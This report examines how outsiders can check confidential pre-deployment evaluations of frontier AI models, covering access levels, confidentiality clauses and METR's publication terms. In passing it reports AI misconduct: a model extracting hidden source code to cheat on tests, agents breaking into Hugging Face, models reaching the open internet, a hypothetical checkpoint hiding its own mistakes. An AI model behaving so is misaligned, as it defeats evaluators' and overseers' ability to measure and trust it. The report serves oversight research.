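# Checking findings about frontier AI models made under confidentiality agreements

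## What is tested in secret, and what checking a result requires

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, often let outside teams test a new model before they release it. These pre-deployment evaluations usually look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and sometimes for signs that the model would work against the people who run it. Developers cite the results when they tell governments and customers that a release is safe enough (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

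Most of this testing happens before the model is on sale and uses private questions, and the testers have usually signed a confidentiality agreement that limits what they may publish. Someone who doubts a published result therefore cannot simply run the test again. How much of the result they can check depends on how the testers worked and what the developer and the testers each have reason to keep private.

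### How an evaluation runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes its tasks, its scoring rules and a draft of its report before it starts testing a model, because the release date may leave little time afterwards. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes this routine in detail.

The developer then gives the team access to a checkpoint, a saved state of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at one point in training. The checkpoint may differ from the version that customers later get. The team usually sends inputs to the developer's computers through a programming interface, or API, and reads the outputs, rather than receiving a copy of the model. Once the developer closes that connection, even the evaluators can no longer rerun their test.

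For tasks that take many steps, the team runs the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts. AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find an item hidden in a target computer system, so that a program can score the attempt. A second language model marks open-ended answers using a rubric that domain experts wrote, and AISI calibrates that model against human markers. Each run produces a transcript, the full record of the model's inputs, outputs and actions.

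Between first access and the final run, the team also works on elicitation, which means changing prompts, tools and settings to get the best performance it can from the model. Without this work, a low score may reflect poor prompting rather than a weak model. AISI writes its advance plan before the final prompts and settings exist, so the plan covers the rules for this tuning but not the prompts and settings themselves. A checker who had only the plan would not know exactly what the evaluators ran.

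AISI allowed a few days for purely automated tests, one to two weeks for a standard evaluation with manual work, and several weeks for the deepest evaluations. The time testers actually get varies as much. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, reported that it got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before release. It had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before release. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported, based on SecureBio's own disclosure, that the nonprofit, which tests biological capabilities, agreed on five business days with GPT-6 Astra and received four. The European Union's code of practice for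 general-purpose AI gives 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

A longer list by the blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, includes an even shorter case, in which AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo declined to formally assess that model because developing the experiments would have taken too long. An AI model compiled the list and a person spot-checked it, so anyone relying on these two entries should check them against Anthropic's own documents.

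Short testing windows weaken the evidence even without secrecy. Charnock and colleagues found that teams with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. When AISI's specialists probe a model by hand, they usually try each scenario only once. A published finding may rest on so few runs that even its authors don't know how much the result would change if the test were repeated.

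### Who tests, and how much they see

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free usage, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also tests some models after release without company involvement, as it did with the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Governments have their own testers, chiefly AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commercial firms also test models. In the safety report it published with GPT-5.5, called a system card, OpenAI lists the security firm Irregular, AISI and CAISI as outside testers of the model's hacking ability.

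An outside team's finding may appear only in such a card. Anthropic, for instance, reported AISI's tests of Claude Opus 5 on simulated networks in its own document. The developer also decides who gets access to its models. In September 2026 Anthropic released its latest model without giving it to AISI first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

How much a tester sees matters as much as who the tester is. Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model by depth:

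| Access | What the evaluators can do | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test only the product that customers use | Little beyond ordinary use |
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs; sometimes also read the model's raw reasoning, or query a version without refusal training or safety filters | Hazardous outputs, and misuse of an unguarded version |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind each word and some internal activity; retrain the model on their own data | Clues to the model's size and design; leaks of ways around safeguards |
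| White-box | Inspect and change internal states; retrain with an objective of their own | Reverse engineering, at the extreme of the parameters themselves |

Evaluators can do even white-box work through an API or on the developer's premises, so the developer does not have to hand over the model's weights (its parameters).

Most outside testing has been black-box. METR (2026) had generous black-box access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could test the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffold and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

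Since the autumn of 2026, some evaluators have worked inside the companies. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal access, but cannot see customer data or the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups, METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November, according to the newsletter writer thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these agreements promise access to checkpoints, source code and training data. Critics doubt how far that access goes. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out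 that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may interview.

The case for evaluators working inside AI companies is strong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development. But working inside also makes results harder to check, because the evidence evaluators get from a company's monitoring logs and staff is the hardest kind for an outsider to gather again.

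### Why both sides keep things private

The developer's simplest reason for confidentiality is commercial. Anthropic says that compute and training information is sensitive, and that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. These risks are realistic. With grey-box access, a skilled team can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it returns, and a list of prompts that defeat a safety filter is as useful to an attacker as to the engineers fixing the filter.

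A model's outputs can themselves be dangerous. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the model, without its API safeguards, sometimes gave potentially hazardous information, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. A transcript would be good evidence for this finding, but publishing it could spread the hazardous information. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposed a compromise for biology in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025): some results would be public, some would go only to trusted experts, and some would not be shared externally. Results would be shared more widely only where there is high confidence that doing so will cause no harm.

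Charnock and colleagues also note that a developer's reputation could suffer if concerning behaviour became public. This reason for secrecy deserves less deference than the others, since it would justify hiding the findings the public most needs. But a reader who sees only a gap in a report cannot tell which reason explains it.

Evaluators also keep secrets, especially their test questions. If a developer logs the questions, they may end up in training data, and a later model's high score would then show only that it had seen the answers. AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, and it looks for ways to share enough to be trusted "without revealing our full testing methodology". Some of its tasks also draw on sensitive knowledge of how an attack would unfold.

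Evaluators also accept the developer's secrecy, partly because they learn more under it. METR values developers being able to share technical details in confidence, and finds it "very reasonable" that they review reports for accidental leaks. In the same note, METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. Others attribute the arrangement to the evaluators' weakness. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". Both explanations can be true of the same contract. Either way, evaluators argue for openness because a claim of independence is more persuasive when someone else can test it.

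### Reproducing, replicating and contesting a finding

The words for checking a result do not always mean the same thing. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science*, a 2019 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, distinguishes reproducing a result from replicating it by the data used. Researchers reproduce a result when they get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. They replicate it when a new study of the same question, with its own data, agrees. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose code and data pass its checks, distinguishes the two by the set-up. In its terms, a different team reproduces a result with the original set-up and replicates it with another. Until 2020 the ACM used the two words the other way round.

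The two schemes can classify the same test of an AI model differently. If a second team runs the same tasks on the same checkpoint, the ACM's scheme calls this a reproduction. Under the National Academies' wording it is closer to a replication, because the model writes fresh answers each time and the team therefore has new data. In practical usage, to *reproduce* a finding is to get the same result from the same model, tests and analysis. To *replicate* it is to reach a consistent result with newly gathered evidence on the same question, for example by running one's own tasks on the released model. "The same result" has to allow for chance, because a frontier model's output varies between runs.

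Developers' documents may follow neither scheme. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) uses "replication testing" for what is really reproduction, running the developer's own evaluation again, in the fullest version with identical prompts and scoring. The document puts tests that outsiders design themselves under "robustness". So when a company writes that an outside team replicated a result, it is worth finding out whether the team used any tasks of its own.

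To *contest* a finding is to argue, for stated reasons, that it is wrong or does not support the conclusions people draw from it. Someone can do this without running anything, but they need to know what the original test was. For example, they could accept every score on a biology test and still object that the test measures general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon.

### The five things a full reproduction needs

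A complete reproduction needs the model, the tasks, the scaffold, the scoring rules and the transcripts. An outsider normally lacks the model, the tasks and the transcripts, and has only parts of the scaffold and the scoring rules.

The model is the hardest thing for a checker to get. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a near-identical version and full documentation are often difficult to obtain, and says that perfect reproduction may be infeasible where it would expose sensitive techniques or infrastructure. Customers never get a "railfree" version. The tasks stay with the evaluator, for the reasons above. Because the developer controls the model and the evaluator controls the tasks, neither could equip a checker alone, even if it wanted to.

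Scaffolds are easier to share. AISI builds its tests on Inspect, a framework it has published for anyone to use. But the framework doesn't specify the particular prompts and tools used in a test, and these can change the result. METR believes the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

An estimate can also depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In some runs the model had exploited faults in the test, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts those runs as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting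 them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of these figures robust. Because it published all three and the rule behind each, readers can dispute its choice of rule without access to the runs, but not its judgement of which runs involved cheating.

Checking a result requires the transcripts, which are the material most often withheld because of confidentiality or hazard. They are also long. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Anyone rechecking such transcripts would need to know how the first reviewers analyzed them.

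A checker who obtains a file must also know that it is the right one. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, helps because in practice any change to the file changes the hash. An evaluator can publish the hash of a set of transcripts on the day of the report and keep the transcripts private. Anyone who receives them later can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

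All five would let someone reproduce a measurement, but the published conclusion may depend on more than the measurement. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It did not trust its own time-horizon figures, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. A second team that reproduced METR's runs exactly would still have to ask OpenAI for those scores to check the conclusion.

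## Reading the confidentiality agreement

The confidentiality agreement determines what evidence the evaluator may give to outsiders, such as transcripts or the scores that OpenAI shared with METR, and who had the power to change the report. Few outsiders ever see a whole agreement. The fullest public text appears to be the appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which contains three excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers.

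OpenAI calls these excerpts illustrative, and they seem to come from at least two different contracts. The excerpts on publication and confidentiality use the term "Supplier" for the tester, while the one on how confidentiality ends uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party". An evaluator may have signed either form or negotiated something else, so these terms may not all have bound the same team. The excerpts still show what OpenAI has asked testers to accept.

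### What OpenAI's clauses require

The publication clause lets a tester use its work for research and academic publication on three conditions. The use must be noncommercial, it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's prior written permission, and the tester must submit the work for OpenAI's written approval before any publication or disclosure. The last condition is an approval right, a term that lets the developer refuse or change an evaluator's publication. The excerpt contains no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no list of acceptable grounds for refusal. If OpenAI never replies, the tester cannot publish.

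The tester might not own its results either. The clause refers to OpenAI licensing the right to use the work "back" to the tester, which makes sense only if the contract had first given the work to OpenAI. In that case, the tester could not share its transcripts with a second team without OpenAI's permission, even if they contained nothing sensitive.

Most of what a checker would want is confidential under the agreement. OpenAI's definition covers its non-public models, their outputs, and any work the tester created by using them. Transcripts, scores computed from them, and the tester's own notes on why the model failed are therefore all confidential, whether or not they would help a rival or an attacker.

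OpenAI treats a model as non-public if it has not released the model to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date, regardless of when the test took place. An evaluator who tests in March and publishes in May can treat the model as public if OpenAI released it in April. This helps evaluators, but their freedom to publish still depends on the developer, because a postponed release keeps the finding confidential for longer.

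The confidentiality clause makes all of the tester's work confidential, with no exception for results from a released model. Read literally, it keeps those results secret even though the publication clause frees them on release. A lawyer might argue that the specific wording on publication should override the general wording on secrecy, but the tester would still need approval, because that condition applies to every publication, whether or not it contains confidential material.

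The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a tester cannot publish its contract. METR has described some of its terms in notes on independence, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the posts containing those notes.

The excerpt on how confidentiality ends is the most favorable to testers. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. The excerpt also exempts information in a noncommercial research publication if OpenAI approved it in writing, or if it results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. Under this wording, a researcher may publish results from a released model without asking OpenAI, while a "Supplier" under the publication clause may not.

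The same excerpt also exempts information that the tester can show was developed independently by staff without access to the confidential material. This comes close to allowing replication, and some evaluators could use it. METR (2026) says that, to protect confidential information, it lets only the researchers on an evaluation generate or see the model's completions. A METR colleague outside that group could in principle run new tests on the released model and publish the results. Testers may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

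### A checkpoint that never ships

OpenAI's definition of a non-public model covers "versions and snapshots", so a checkpoint can remain non-public even after the developer releases a later one. Suppose an evaluator tests a checkpoint in March and finds that it hides evidence of its own mistakes. The developer retrains the model and in April releases a checkpoint that behaves better. In May the evaluator wants to publish both results. The April model is public, but the March checkpoint is a snapshot that no customer has used. Because it will never be released, it stays non-public under the publication clause, and the evaluator needs written permission to describe how it behaved.

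The evaluator could wait for the two-year limit to pass. But the developer might then argue that the finding is a trade secret, which in US law means, roughly, information that is valuable because others lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A description of the training method that caused the behaviour would probably qualify. It is much less clear that the behaviour alone would, though a developer could argue that rivals would learn from it which methods fail. The start of the two years is also unclear, because the period runs from "disclosure" and the evaluator generated the transcript, so OpenAI never disclosed it to them.

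Findings about the March checkpoint matter little to a customer asking whether today's product is safe, since nobody will use that checkpoint. They matter more to anyone asking whether training removed a problem or only taught the model to hide it. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could catch such behaviour. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed much less of it, since they may have learned to evade detection. A record of earlier checkpoints would help to show whether that had happened, but the agreement's wording keeps this evidence private longest.

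OpenAI has allowed some of this evidence to be published. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) gives results from an early checkpoint, including three attempts at each of two long programming tasks. All of those attempts failed, as did the later version's. These results were dull, so we can learn little from them about what OpenAI would do with an embarrassing one.

The wording leaves other cases unsettled. Testers sometimes get a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. If OpenAI releases the version with safeguards, the helpful-only version still looks like a separate, unreleased model, so the outputs that best show a dangerous ability would stay confidential. The model's raw reasoning raises a similar problem if customers can use the model without seeing that reasoning. It is doubtful whether a model that only selected customers can use counts as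 released to the general public. A model that OpenAI has withdrawn is an easier case, because the literal wording requires only that OpenAI released it at some point.

### How METR's terms with OpenAI worked in practice

METR has described its terms often enough to allow a comparison. OpenAI reviewed METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had removed: details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. He said that none of these removals affected METR's conclusions or tone.

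That may well be right, but a checker would have wanted at least two of the items, the reasoning extracts and the checklist. Someone else could reread the extracts and interpret them differently. The checklist contains OpenAI's answers to questions that METR could not settle by testing, such as whether training had pushed the model to hide its reasoning. The checklist's exact wording determines what OpenAI vouched for.

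In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR summarised those answers in a table and said that it had not independently verified them. In one entry, METR wrote only that OpenAI had shared confidential information about METR's assumptions. METR concluded that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would probably stay below 20 hours over the next six months. Its calculation allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had similarly capable models internally 60 days before release. METR chose the 60 days itself, then received confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. Readers can repeat the extrapolation from METR's description, but they cannot see why METR became more confident.

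METR's notes on independence for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol are nearly identical. In both, METR reports an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidentiality and intellectual property issues, not approving conclusions about safety or risk. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of OpenAI's review, but warns in both notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that was public by then.

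METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI did not misuse its power in these cases. The informal understanding is much weaker evidence about the next case, because outsiders cannot enforce it, METR probably could not either, and it lasts only as long as the people on both sides want it to. OpenAI might have been able to block the 20-hour limit, for example, because that conclusion rested partly on confidential information.

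### The joint report without an approval right

In the spring of 2026, METR tried different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, as notice, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.

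METR was unusually frank in disclosing that any company could leave silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved non-public information for the report. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether any others started and left. A company could apparently read its own private report before deciding whether to leave.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted these redactions explicitly only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report opens with a redaction statement, a public note on what the companies removed and whether it mattered. In it, METR says that, except where noted, its conclusions did not depend on anything else the companies had removed. METR also says that the companies removed several interesting supporting details that it did not note. A redaction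 statement with no exceptions therefore means that the evaluator thinks its conclusions hold despite the redactions, though readers may not have all the evidence.

METR also held back some material voluntarily. It says that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. An evaluator can therefore have full editorial control on paper and still leave things out to protect its future access.

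The new terms did not apply to METR's other work. OpenAI again required review and approval for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, which came out a month later. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in in August, OpenAI could redact non-public information, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

### Anthropic, Google and the government institutes

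Anthropic's terms changed more than OpenAI's. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage its work. Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a mutual confidentiality agreement and changed nothing. It also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's own report. METR looked at what Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether they mattered to any disagreement. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise one important redacted passage, and Anthropic did.

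By March 2026, METR was describing a broader power in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), under which Anthropic could veto the whole review as well as redact sensitive information. METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between two models. Two other terms helped readers by letting METR say whether anything had been redacted and tell the public about the review while it was under way.

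Anthropic kept its veto over METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, in which the lowest answer option for the key question was "<50%". METR published this criticism with no redactions, which is some evidence that Anthropic does not use its veto to block criticism.

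METR also published two versions of each of these 2026 reviews, one of Anthropic's original report and one that accounted for its revisions, so readers can see which criticisms METR dropped and why. In the original version of the May review, for example, METR disclosed that one survey respondent had never directly answered the key question, though Anthropic had reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR removed this criticism from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the claim. Publishing both versions makes it much harder for a review process to soften a report without readers noticing.

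In October 2026 Anthropic gave up its veto over what the METR team now working inside the company publishes. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions covering areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, adds that METR may describe the nature of a redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction is justified. It also reports that Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three levels, and that those at the lowest, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and still need permission to publish. METR's freedom to publish therefore doesn't extend to SecureBio's findings about the same model.

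METR's work at Anthropic falls under more than one agreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after that announcement, but its terms were different and let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. A separate agreement covers METR's investigation of incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during security tests. Anthropic says this agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides must agree to any extension.

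The table sets these terms side by side, as METR and its staff have described them.

| Published | Subject | What the developer could do | What METR removed or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Review the text | Checklist details, longer reasoning extracts, context on an interim report |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | Review the text | Nothing |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Review and approve | Nothing in conclusions or tone |
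| March 2026 | Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Redact, or veto the whole | Wording of one minor criticism |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's report on automated R&D | Redact, or veto the whole | Nothing |
| May 2026 | Four companies' internal AI agents | Redact its own information, or leave silently | Supporting details |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approve | Nothing in conclusions or tone |
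| November 2026 | Speed of AI research at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The last row matters most to a checker. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but it could show readers less of the evidence than in some reports that the developer could have vetoed. A published conclusion is more trustworthy when the developer has given up its veto, but it is no easier to check.

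Google has disclosed less, and the clearest public account of terms it has accepted is METR's description of the joint report. The appendix of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) may contain more, since the index's company survey included six questions on outside testing before release and Google DeepMind returned it. The index's grades are less useful here. OpenAI leads in risk assessment partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing", but a company can engage many testers without letting any of them publish freely.

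Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published the text of an agreement with a developer. When a company reports an institute's results in its own system card, as Anthropic did with AISI's tests of Claude Opus 5, a checker can't tell from the card who chose the wording or whether the institute could have objected, and has to ask the institute.

### The defence of review, and the objection

OpenAI defends confidentiality agreements by saying that they let it share things it would otherwise keep to itself, and that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It points to reports published after such a review, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on the earlier model o1. It also says that payment never depends on the results.

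There is good evidence that deeper access improves findings. During METR's 2025 review, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's visible reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A tester with access to only the public model could hardly have prompted that correction. For the joint report, the companies told METR enough about their models' architecture for it to conclude that these models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits this depth of access with allowing a conclusion about risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

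The November assessment shows a benefit and a drawback of confidential access. METR reviewed Anthropic's private risk report as well as the public one, and said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Only someone who had seen both reports could have told the public that. But METR also said that the redactions limited how it could communicate its more detailed estimates. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

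McCandlish's argument reasonably supports withholding particular facts, but it gives much weaker support to a general right of approval. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, but the published clause lets it refuse for any reason. Accuracy is also open to interpretation, since a company that dislikes a conclusion will often sincerely believe it is inaccurate. The reports OpenAI lists don't settle the matter, because any report it refused to approve would be missing from the list.

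Much depends on whether developers would still share as much if they gave up the right to approve reports. Anthropic's October terms suggest that at least one will, since it gave METR its deepest access yet and kept only the right to redact. If a company can protect customer data and model architecture by redacting, it is hard to see why it would also need the power to stop a report. Work on biological weapons may be an exception because a whole finding might be hazardous, but even then, a list of hazardous content to withhold would be a narrower restriction than requiring permission to publish.

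### What the terms do to the evidence

A reader rarely knows whether a developer used its power over a particular report. To see how much that uncertainty matters, suppose that 20% of new models have a dangerous problem. Testers detect it in 80% of the models that have it, and raise a false alarm on 10% of those that don't.

In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 20 have the problem. Testers catch 16 of these and miss four. They wrongly flag eight of the other 80 and clear 72. If every report appears as the testers wrote it, 76 are reassuring, and four of those are about models with the problem. A reassuring report therefore lowers the chance that a model has the problem from 20% to 4/76, or about 5%.

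Now suppose that developers can edit half of the 24 adverse findings into reassuring ones, and that they are equally likely to edit real problems and false alarms. This turns eight real problems and four false alarms into reassuring reports. There are now 88 reassuring reports, 12 of them about models that have the problem, so a reassuring report lowers the chance of a problem only to about 14%.

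Suppose instead that nobody edits the findings but developers can block publication, and that half of the 100 evaluations go unpublished for ordinary reasons, whatever they found. Of the other 50, 12 are adverse, and developers block half of those. Readers then see no results for 56 models, 14 of which have the problem. If a model has no published evaluation, the chance that it has the problem therefore rises from 20% to 25%.

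| | What the reader sees | Models | With the problem | Chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | Reassuring report | 76 | 4 | 5% |
| | Adverse report | 24 | 16 | 67% |
| Half of adverse findings edited | Reassuring report | 88 | 12 | 14% |
| | Adverse report | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Half unpublished anyway, half of remaining adverse findings blocked | Reassuring report | 38 | 2 | 5% |
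| | Adverse report | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| | Nothing | 56 | 14 | 25% |

If the agreement lets the developer edit reports, every reassuring report is weaker evidence, including the honest ones, because readers can't tell which ones were edited. If the developer can only block publication, the published reports remain as informative as before, but readers can't tell whether a missing report was blocked because of a bad finding or went unpublished for an ordinary reason.

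These figures depend on the assumptions, and the editing rate is deliberately high. METR says that OpenAI's reviews changed none of its conclusions. If developers could turn only one adverse finding in ten into a reassuring one, a reassuring report would still bring the chance down to about 7%. Review can also improve reports. If a developer used it only to show testers that their eight false alarms were mistakes, every remaining adverse report would be right, and a reassuring report would mean slightly less risk than it would without review. So a reader needs to know what changed during review, and two published versions of a report are much better evidence of that than an assurance about tone.

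The more common silence is, the less it tells a reader. If every evaluation led to a report unless the developer blocked it, only the 12 blocked evaluations would be missing, and eight of those 12 models would have the problem. Silence would then imply a 67% chance of the problem, the same as an adverse report. In practice silence is very common, partly because evaluators try to keep it uninformative. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename and warns its staff that even confirming a lack of access reveals information by exclusion. These precautions are sensible, but they also make a blocked report harder to notice.

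A company will find it much harder to block a report unnoticed if the evaluator can announce the evaluation at the start. Anthropic let METR say publicly that its 2026 reviews were under way, so if Anthropic had used its veto, people would have noticed that an expected review never came out. By contrast, the silent exit in the joint report would have made a company that left look the same as one that never took part.

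## Establishing what was claimed and about which model

A published finding usually combines several claims that need different kinds of checking. Suppose a system card contains this passage: "The model solved 40% of our laboratory troubleshooting tasks, against 60% for novices. We therefore judge that it remains below the danger threshold." The percentages are measurements, but the second sentence is a judgment based on the assumptions that a model which fails these tasks lacks the dangerous ability, that the evaluators got the model's best performance, and that the tested version behaves like the one customers use.

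A checker should therefore begin by listing every claim separately, with its exact wording, source and date. The date matters because developers revise their documents. Anthropic corrected some evaluation numbers in its Claude 4 system card after publication and noted this in a changelog. OpenAI changed several scores in its GPT-6 Astra announcement within hours of publishing it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). A saved copy of the page, ideally with its hash, settles later arguments about what the developer first claimed.

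### What a scope statement contains

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed recipe for such an inventory. It separates judgments from measurements by how authors use a number. A claim is a judgment if the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses the number to argue that a developer may release a model, that the model is above or below a threshold, or that its safeguards are adequate. So the same 40% figure can be a plain description in one paper and part of a safety argument in another.

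Each claim then gets a scope statement with four parts. The right-hand column fills them in for the invented 40%.

| Part | What to record | The invented 40% |
|---|---|---|
| System | A training checkpoint, a launch checkpoint, a version with relaxed refusals, a stand-in for the product, or the product itself | A checkpoint from two weeks before release, with relaxed refusals |
| Environment | Offline, in live use, or in a protected copy of the live system | Offline |
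| Components | How the team elicited and scored answers; any monitoring, post-processing or human review | One attempt per task, no tools, a second model as marker |
| Uncertainty | Differences between the test and real use, the marker's errors, whether the model may have recognised the test | Marker's error rate unknown; nobody looked for signs that the model recognised the test |

A judgment should not go beyond the measurements behind it. With this scope, the evaluators could fairly write that the checkpoint did worse than novices when it had one attempt and no tools, but they could not say much about what a patient user could do with the released model, a search engine, and ten attempts. It also helps to record the threshold used for a judgment, who set it, and whether they set it before seeing the score.

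### The proposal to NeurIPS

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, to require an inventory from any paper that makes a safety claim about a frontier model. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI and another British group published evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted key sections and relied heavily on internal methods.

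The rule would cover models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. It would also cover any paper that reports a test for help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, regardless of the model's size or the test's result. Authors would sort each claim into one of three levels.

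| Level | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data, version identifiers and instructions for a rerun | Full empirical weight |
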